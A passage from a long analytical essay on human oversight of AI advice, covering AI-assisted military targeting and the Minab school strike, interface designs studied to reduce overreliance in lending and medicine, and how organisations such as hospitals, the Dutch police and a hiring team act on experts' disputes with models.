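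The military wants to do targeting with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Much of the cell's work was presumably routine work that software can do. But some of its members handled the evidence on each target directly, which gave them a chance to notice that something was wrong.

An explanation with every target would not necessarily solve this. As the War on the Rocks article points out, questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time that the machine saved. The artillery targeter might just skim a written rationale and feel reassured before he clicks. The article also warns that the software can determine which options a commander sees. An explanation of why a building is on the list doesn't show him what the system left off, just as a box on an X-ray doesn't show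 a physician what the AI missed.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, gives figures from Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm. The American military began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 apparent American strikes there in the two years before that and 153 in the two years after. The civilian deaths it documented rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. But the United States also loosened its targeting rules in that period and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether Maven made any difference.

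### Whether approval amounts to control

The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. In spring 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official added that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

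At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives, hosted the hearing. Its notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Several of the witnesses work for human rights campaign groups, and the testimony is informed opinion rather than a measurement of how officers behave.

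The Pentagon and the witnesses could both be right, because Hegseth's claim is about who gives the order, while the witnesses' is about whether that person can tell good targets from bad ones and stop the bad ones. Suppose two officers each approved all 100 targets they were given. One looked at recent images of every site and found nothing wrong, while the other clicked through a list. Both made the decisions and are responsible for them, but only the first could have caught an error.

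According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the targeting process. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI involved. A commander who can't find out where a recommendation came from will have trouble showing that relying on it was reasonable.

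Meanwhile, the tools are becoming faster. Tucker (2026) reports on an agentic-AI tool that aims to give US commanders new target options "within seconds".

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

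These facts come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which also gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not released that investigation, and the officials who described it spoke anonymously. They said that it found a series of preventable failures:

- American intelligence still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
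- The order for an overwhelming first assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to check each one.
- The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and the one at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.
- Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

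According to the officials, the school was already wrongly classified as a barracks when it was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day. They did not say that an AI made the classification error. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

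According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two senior House Democrats cited the strike as an example of AI misuse in a letter to President Trump and raised the possibility that the military had acted on faulty advice from a chatbot. The officials did not mention any such advice in their account. The strike could have happened without any AI, because people working from the same database would have seen the same wrong label. Maven may still have made the strike more likely if people who trusted the software did fewer checks of their own, but that can't be determined without the full report.

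If the officials are right about the old classification, an ordinary explanation would probably not have prevented the strike. It might have cited the site's value as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which would have accurately described the basis for the recommendation and looked convincing. To raise doubt, the screen would have had to show a recent picture of the site or the date when somebody last confirmed the classification. An explanation based only on the main database couldn't have included the analyst's 2019 remarks.

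Palantir has since added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. They may well be useful, but they also give staff more reason to hold the expectation that the officials criticised, so staff could check even less.

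Official findings remain scarce. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to verify applies with or without AI. The Pentagon says its own investigation is continuing. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, and bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. Banner and Backbone reported in late November that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike.

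### American and British rules

The main American rule on human judgement is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designers of weapon systems with autonomous functions to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Lyngaas points out, it does not specify what is appropriate. Because it is a rule for weapon systems, it also gives little guidance on how much a person must examine a target that software like Maven has recommended.

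The directive may soon change. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its drafters had contemplated. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the framework "absolutely needs updating", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and the lessons of the Iran war, and expected the policy to change more often in future. In his answer, he did not say whether the human role would grow or shrink.

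Traceability is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. This would help investigators after a mistaken strike. The War on the Rocks article gives the example of a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which they couldn't do if an AI had chosen the target through a process nobody could trace. But a record that investigators can read months later may not help an officer with six minutes to decide, and the principle doesn't require the system to explain each recommendation to her.

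A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for putting such principles into practice, including real-time monitoring. In an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well projects follow them. It surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

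Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the review's director noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

Congress has used the annual defence bill to require the heads of intelligence agencies, which supply much of the information behind targets, to track how their AI performs on qualities including transparency and accountability (Toh, 2025). In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh warns that this could become a box-ticking exercise unless somebody turns these general words into specific tests.

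British policy is more explicit about outputs. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 ethical principles require that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to gain that understanding. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, sets out how defence projects should apply the principles. The British rules come closer than the American ones to requiring explanations, but they too leave whoever applies them to decide what counts as appropriate understanding.

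British targeting practice also separates the question of whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise, which a single approval can blur. According to the War on the Rocks article, a legal adviser considers the first question and a policy adviser the second. In the article's example, a lawful strike on a commander would wreck secret ceasefire talks. An explanation of why the system identified the commander would not help anyone judge that risk.

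International negotiations have so far concentrated on autonomous weapons rather than tools that recommend targets. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 failed to produce a mandate for a binding treaty on such weapons. Banner and Backbone quotes a UN description of them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A tool that recommends targets for an officer to accept would fall outside that description, even if she accepts them very quickly.

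## Ways of presenting AI advice that make errors easier to catch

A loan officer usually has the time and the documents to check an AI's advice. But people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort, so adding an explanation may not change much. A bank can also change what the officer sees first, what she has to do before the recommendation appears, and how much work it takes to verify a claim.

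### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest change is to hide the recommendation until the officer has entered her own decision. She reads the carpenter's file without having seen the 82%, and if the recommendation differs from her decision, she has a reason to look again. Steps like this, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick judgements and prompt people to think them through. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs do the same for doctors.

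In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

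| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of questions people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing steps. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing steps make people rely less on correct advice.

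The three steps did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the other designs. Average trust and preference did not differ between the two kinds of design by more than chance could explain, so the results only partly support the trade-off the paper describes, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. There is clearer evidence that participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

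Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for people with high and low need for cognition, a personality measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers), so the difference in benefit may be small.

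The results are less encouraging for professional decisions. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice used it less, even though it was more accurate than they were. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Experts may also take longer. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior kidney and obstetric clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising the AI's output, although clinicians overall reported a lower mental workload.

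If the bank asks for the officer's decision first, it should not show that decision to the model. Otherwise, the model could repeat the officer's mistake, and she could take its answer for an independent second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse.

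### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the problem is the recommendation, because it fixes people's attention on one answer. He imagines two friends, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants AI systems to work like Prudence, and calls this evaluative AI. The loan officer would see evidence for and against each option (approving the loan, offering a smaller one or declining), but no recommendation.

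When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. The audience was imagining a difficult personal decision, though, and an officer with forty applications to get through might choose differently. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore.

Le and colleagues built a version that calculates how strongly each fact supports an option:

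weight of a fact = log(how common the fact is if the option is true ÷ how common it is if the option is false).

Suppose 30% of the bank's defaulters had a sharp fall in income beforehand, compared with 10% of borrowers who repaid. The fall then has a weight of log(3) = 1.1 towards default. If 40% of defaulters and 80% of those who repaid had a clean credit history, a clean history has a weight of log(0.5) = −0.7. The total of 0.4 points slightly towards default. An officer who knows that the carpenter's income fell because of the van can set aside the first weight, which leaves evidence favouring repayment. Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent of each other among defaulters and among borrowers who repaid, which is often untrue of financial data.

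In one experiment, 302 online participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. When the model was wrong, participants who saw evidence for all three prices but no prediction agreed with it 53.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for those who saw its prediction with supporting evidence. The first group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right (24.4% compared with 17.8%). Both groups took about 18 minutes.

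The researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If p is the model's accuracy and the two effects stay the same size, they balance when

(1 − p) × 20.6 = p × 6.6, so p = 20.6 ÷ 27.2 = 0.76.

If the model is right more than about 76% of the time, this design would turn people away from more right answers than wrong ones. It also can't help when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw it chose medium, but the true price was high.

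*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. Its 375 online participants used a model that was 75% accurate to estimate how likely various people were to earn more than the median income. Participants who could open the evidence for and against with two buttons were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and took 52 seconds per decision instead of 41. Only 63% of them opened both sides every time. Having to open the evidence can't be the whole reason, because people who saw it automatically did not do significantly better either. The model's accuracy may be part of the reason, since the gain and the loss in Le and colleagues' experiment would cancel out at almost exactly 75%.

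The best evidence from practising experts comes from a study with a related design. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 American critical-care physicians. Physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers picked difficult cases, on which the AI often performed poorly, and had five specialists rate every possible treatment.

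| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation did best, although the researchers had expected the lists to give physicians more room for their own reasoning. Its advantage over the list of options to avoid was statistically clear, but none of the three formats was clearly better than no AI. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often adapted it, for example by keeping the advice on fluids and changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let physicians focus more on the patient. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

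The lists named treatments without arguing for and against each one, so this is not a full test of Miller's idea, but it does suggest that removing the recommendation won't necessarily protect an expert's judgement. Other information can also influence experts the way a recommendation would. In one case in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), many clinicians were torn between fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and all those who saw that most of their peers had not used the drugs gave fluids.

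### Links and marked passages

A written rationale is easier to check if each claim links to its source. If a loan officer can click on "income halved last year" and see the relevant line of a carpenter's tax return, she can verify the figure in seconds. She may also notice a van purchase a few lines below that could explain the drop. Similarly, marking the relevant region of an image shows the reader where to check a claim about it. But a link only helps her verify the claim attached to it, not the prediction that the carpenter will default.

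*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of explaining GPT-4's verdicts, highlighted phrases and written reasons. Participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the trained tutors followed it in 66.0% of cases with the verdict alone, 65.4% with highlighted phrases and 75.0% with written reasons. Across both groups, written reasons increased overreliance and highlighting had no clear effect on it. Neither made people significantly more accurate, and both slowed them down. The trained tutors took about 6 seconds per answer with the verdict alone and 10 to 11 with either kind of explanation.

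The highlighted phrases were in a short text that participants had to read anyway, so highlighting couldn't save them much work. A link into a forty-page loan file saves far more, and explanations in the maze experiments reduced overreliance when they saved a lot of work. Links are therefore promising for lending, but a study of short texts can't confirm that they help there.

Marks can also mislead people who don't know enough to reject them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how well nine readers could find aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI's marks were false, very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, the same as without the marks. Inexperienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. The groups were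 tiny, but the result fits the idea that a mark helps someone who can judge what is under it.

### Showing uncertainty or withholding advice

A system can also show how sure it is, so the officer knows where to spend her time. This has not reliably helped. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not do measurably better than those who saw only an explanation. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students, explanations may have done more harm when shown alongside probabilities.

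A stricter option, which researchers call abstention, is for the system to give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a lending model is wrong on 20 of 100 applications. If it withholds advice on 20 applications that include 10 of its mistakes, its error rate on the other 80 falls from 20% to 12.5%. If it withholds advice at random, the rate stays at 20%. Either way, loan officers must decide those 20 applications without help.

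In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Their 455 online participants made eight personal-finance decisions. Some learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and twice saw the message "No advice available." The others got advice every time. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often people in each group changed their answer to match the AI's.

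Among the 30% or so of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of the advice was 53.3% with the selective AI and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among the rest, it was 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance in the first group to relief from having to weigh up advice every time. Selective advice could help with professionals who ignore good systems, but the "experts" in this study were identified only by their own ratings.

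The experiment doesn't show that abstention helps people catch errors, because the AI's advice was always sound. The researchers also chose at random when to withhold advice, so the advice this AI did give was no better than the other AI's. Confident participants still became more willing to accept it. A bank whose system abstains on the wrong cases could get the same increase in acceptance, and its officers would then follow more bad advice.

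### A second model as critic

The researchers who studied consultants arguing with GPT-4 recommended using a separate model to criticise the first one's output. For example, the second model could flag that the rationale shown to the loan officer leaves out why the carpenter's income fell. AI Watchdog similarly proposes agents that monitor conversations for manipulative tactics. Both are proposals, and the study of consultants did not test whether a critic would have helped them.

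A critic is useful only if it objects more often to wrong recommendations than to right ones. Suppose the lending model is wrong on 20 of 100 applications, and the critic objects to 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones. It raises 12 justified objections and 16 unjustified ones, so 43% of its objections are justified. These would help the officer choose which applications to check, even though most of them are unjustified. If the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the lending model and objects to only 20% of the wrong recommendations, 20% of its objections are justified, which is no better than picking applications at random.

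Two models with similar training could easily share blind spots. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where another reading can correct an AI's error only if the human readers haven't made the same error. A critic that reads the tax return is therefore likely to be more useful than one that sees only the first model's rationale. The bank should also count how many good recommendations officers abandon because of the critic.

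### Training on known errors

A bank could show its officers past cases that the system got wrong and teach them any pattern in the errors. They might learn, for example, that the system underrates self-employed people who have just bought equipment.

General warnings are probably not enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the time of a decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common reasoning errors. That teaching covered the doctors' own biases, so the research is only weak evidence about practice with one AI system's known mistakes, which are much more specific.

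The bank can't know whether applicants it refused would have repaid, so its examples of mistaken advice to decline have to come from loans that officers approved anyway, and those borrowers may have been unusually likely to repay. The lessons also become outdated when the model changes. If developers retrain it to account for equipment purchases, officers who still discount its warnings about self-employed applicants will start rejecting correct advice.

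### The loan screen, redesigned

A redesigned screen could combine several of these ideas. Suppose the carpenter declared 42,000 euros the year before last and 21,000 last year, after deducting 21,000 for the van. The original screen showed the officer "decline, 82% risk of default".

| Change | What the officer sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| She decides first | The file without a score | Whether the file alone persuades her |
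| Evidence on both sides | His income and the size of the loan count against him, and his credit history counts for him | Which fact separates her view from the system's |
| Links | "Income fell from €42,000 to €21,000", linked to the tax returns | Whether the figures are right and why they changed |
| A list of what is missing | "The model does not use equipment purchases" | Whether the system could have known about the van |
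| Recalculation | A box for one-off expenses | How much of the 82% depends on the van |
| Past results | Outcomes for similar self-employed borrowers | Whether the system has made this mistake before |

The officer reads the file and enters "approve". The screen then shows the system's recommendation and the evidence on both sides, and she sees that the fall in income is the main disagreement. She opens the tax return, finds the deduction, and enters 21,000 euros as a one-off expense. The model runs again with an income of 42,000. The 38 points for the fall disappear, and the loan now adds 16 points instead of 31 because it is smaller relative to his income. The new risk is

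20 + 16 − 7 = 29%.

Subtracting the 38 points from 82% would have left 44%. She still has to decide how much to lend. The screen records both the 82% and the 29%, in case an officer invents an expense to get the answer she wants.

The bank's past results include 40 self-employed borrowers with a similar fall in income and a predicted risk of around 80%. Of these, 12 defaulted, compared with the 32 or so implied by the predictions. This supports her suspicion, although officers presumably approved those loans because they knew something reassuring. If the pattern holds, the bank could have the system withhold its recommendation for this group until developers add equipment purchases to the model. The bank would not add a critic until it had tested one on old loans.

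The bank may not want to pay for the extra step on every application. It could ask for the officer's decision on all loans above a certain size and on a random sample of smaller ones. If it asked only when the system was about to recommend declining, the officer could infer the recommendation from being asked.

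## What organisations do with a dispute

Suppose the loan officer approves the carpenter's loan after the redesigned screen recalculates his risk at 29%. The model still doesn't account for equipment purchases. When another officer reviews the application of a plumber who has just bought a van, she may not think to ask about it. The first officer's dispute will help the plumber only if it reaches somebody who can change the model.

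### From an override to a better model

The bank has to decide who may override the AI system. Zara's managers could change any price themselves, whereas child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Requiring approval stops some bad overrides but also discourages good ones.

The bank also has to decide what officers write down. If an entry just reads "approved against recommendation", developers learn only that somebody disagreed. They can do much more with an entry that gives the missing fact (a €21,000 van), the document that proves it, and whether the model had access to it. It also matters who reads the entries. If only her manager reads them, an officer will probably write whatever makes her look careful.

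One override is a poor reason to change a model, since the officer may be wrong. To learn whether the officers or the model need correcting, the bank has to group logged overrides by reason and compare each group's outcomes with the model's predictions. Suppose officers approve 50 loans against the model's advice because the borrower is a long-standing customer. The model predicted 20 defaults among them, and 19 occur. The officers' reason added almost no information to the model's prediction, and the bank should tell them so. If officers cite an equipment purchase for another 50 approvals, and 8 borrowers default when the model predicted 35, developers have good grounds to add equipment purchases to the model.

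### The asthma rule

The best-known example of experts finding and removing a model's mistake comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

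The model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia matched the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The model learned the rule from these outcomes. A hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatic patients home, although they would have been at much higher risk without intensive care.

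The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could read what they had learned. On one dataset, a neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They knew several ways to fix that, but other errors might have gone unnoticed. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the asthma problem by changing a single weight.

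Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with records of 14,199 patients and a newer kind of readable model. It gives each fact about a patient a score, adds some scores for pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability:

chance of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total score)).

Experts can view each fact's scores as a graph. The model learned the asthma rule again. A physician who objects to the rule can have the asthma score set to zero or the graph redrawn so that asthma raises the risk.

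Suppose a patient's other scores add up to −1.5 and asthma contributes −0.5. The total is −2.0, which gives a 12% chance of death. Without the asthma score, the total is −1.5 and the chance is 18%. If a physician redraws the graph so that asthma contributes +0.5, the total is −1.0 and the chance is 27%. We can't tell from the data whether 18% or 27% is closer to the truth, because so few of the asthmatics in it went without intensive treatment. The physician can see that the rule is dangerous, but has to use judgement to choose a replacement.

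The new model was readable without losing accuracy. It ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for random forests, a common method that is hard to read. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, similar patterns that the original team had missed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the readable rules of the time didn't include them.

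Whether an objection to a rule is valid may depend on what the model is for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for an insurer, which wants to predict deaths under normal care. The model needs repair only before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The asthma problem could also arise in bank lending. Suppose loan officers approve self-employed applicants with new vans only after checking their tax returns carefully. Because of these checks, the approved borrowers will repay unusually well. A model trained on the results may learn that buying a van lowers risk. If the bank then approves such applicants automatically, it removes the checks that made lending to them safe.

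The pneumonia case shows that experts can remove a bad rule when they can read it. It doesn't show how a working hospital handles a dispute, because the team caught the rule before any patient depended on it. The team also examined the whole model. A doctor who saw only explanations of individual predictions might have noticed the problem, but only when the patient had asthma.

### Flaws that nobody is looking for

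Doctors can easily object to a rule about asthma, because asthma is a named input and every doctor knows that it is bad for the lungs. Many flaws are less obvious. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

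The researchers built models with this flaw to test whether explanations would reveal it. They added a hospital tag to all the hand X-rays of children in one age group and trained a model on them. They added the tag to X-rays of other children, and counted the model as flawed if this changed its prediction to the tagged age group for more than 85% of them. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

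When an image contained a tag, heat maps of the flawed model often highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model was sound and didn't use it, so an expert could wrongly dispute a sound model. When the image had no tag, the heat maps gave no clear sign that the flawed model relied on one. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible flaws. The table gives the median ratings.

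| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one even without a warning. But their median rating for the flawed model was 3, which is noncommittal, and a hospital could easily buy a model with that rating. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the flawed model. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on something a person has chosen to test, so they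 are most useful to someone who already suspects a problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown flaws, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. That would be useful to developers, but a radiologist reading a scan would not necessarily notice a measurable difference between explanations.

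People need to suspect a fault before explanations can help them find it, and records of disputes could give them a reason to. Suppose radiologists override a model on 4% of the X-rays from most hospitals but on 15% of those from one. Even if nobody has noticed the tag, the developers can look for what is different about that hospital's images, then cover the tag and see whether the predictions change. But they will find the pattern only if the hospitals record their overrides and somebody combines the records.

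### Police officers who replaced the predictions

Some organisations appoint people to interpret a model for decision-makers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg et al., 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the Dutch police did this with a crime prediction system. The system coloured squares on a map where it expected crimes such as burglary during a particular four-hour period. Police managers rarely looked at the map, so intelligence officers had to explain it to them.

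At first the officers passed on the map's predictions. To produce a weekly overview for one police station, an officer had to select a time period from a menu 168 times and type the predictions into a document. Managers found the lists too long, and the lists gave no causes. The developers wanted the officers to add local knowledge, for instance that drug users might be committing the burglaries in an area with poor locks.

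The officers then tried to find out why a square turned red. They asked the developers for a tool that would show how the system had reached each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three variables would be a start. The developers replied that this was hard to extract from the algorithm, and sent a general list of the variables it used. So the officers searched police records for plausible causes and asked colleagues about local houses, locks and street lighting. They wrote a rationale for each prediction without any way to know whether it matched how the system had reached it.

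Managers liked these reports and began to act on them. But the officers still had to guess why the system had made a prediction, and some lost trust in it. They increasingly replaced its predictions with their own, based on police data and tools they could understand. "We don't refer to CAS [the system] anymore," one officer said. A manager still praised the system for giving direction to police work.

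The people closest to the predictions disputed them so thoroughly that they stopped using them, and the managers seem not to have realised. By the usual measures this would still look like successful adoption, since the police kept the system and managers followed the advice they received. The developers also learned little from the dispute. One said they were letting it go because the officers at the stations knew most about local crime.

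An ethnography can't show whether the officers' own recommendations were better or worse than the system's. The police couldn't tell either without a record of which predictions the officers had replaced and what happened afterwards. Explanations might have kept the officers engaged with the system, but the experience at Tapestry suggests they could also have given the officers more reasons to overrule good predictions.

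### Experts and developers building a hiring model

The Dutch intelligence officers received a finished system, but experts may have more influence while developers are still building one. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) is a two-year study of the development of a system for selecting job candidates at a large international organisation.

The developers at first wanted to keep the hiring experts out of the process, because machine learning might find out from data which candidates would do well, without relying on recruiters' beliefs. But the system also had to be useful to the organisation's own experts. The developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended up with a practice that combined the two.

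Here an objection could change the model itself, which didn't happen at the Dutch police. But suppose recruiters object whenever a model recommends candidates without a degree. If developers adjust it until the objections stop, the model may end up reproducing the recruiters' preferences, even if candidates without degrees do the job just as well. Recruiters would then rarely dispute its recommendations, but it would be of little use. Developers need to test an expert's objection against the data where they can, as the bank did with its long-standing customers.

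The work also changes the experts. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024) conclude in *Hiring algorithms* that human resources staff may gain influence over managers who value AI outputs, but lose opportunities to develop and apply their own expertise. Similarly, the Dutch intelligence officers' work had low status before the system arrived, and they later described themselves as partners of the managers. This influence may not last, because a recruiter who spends years passing on a model's scores gets little practice at judging candidates and will be less able to tell when a score is wrong.

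### Paying people to look for rare errors

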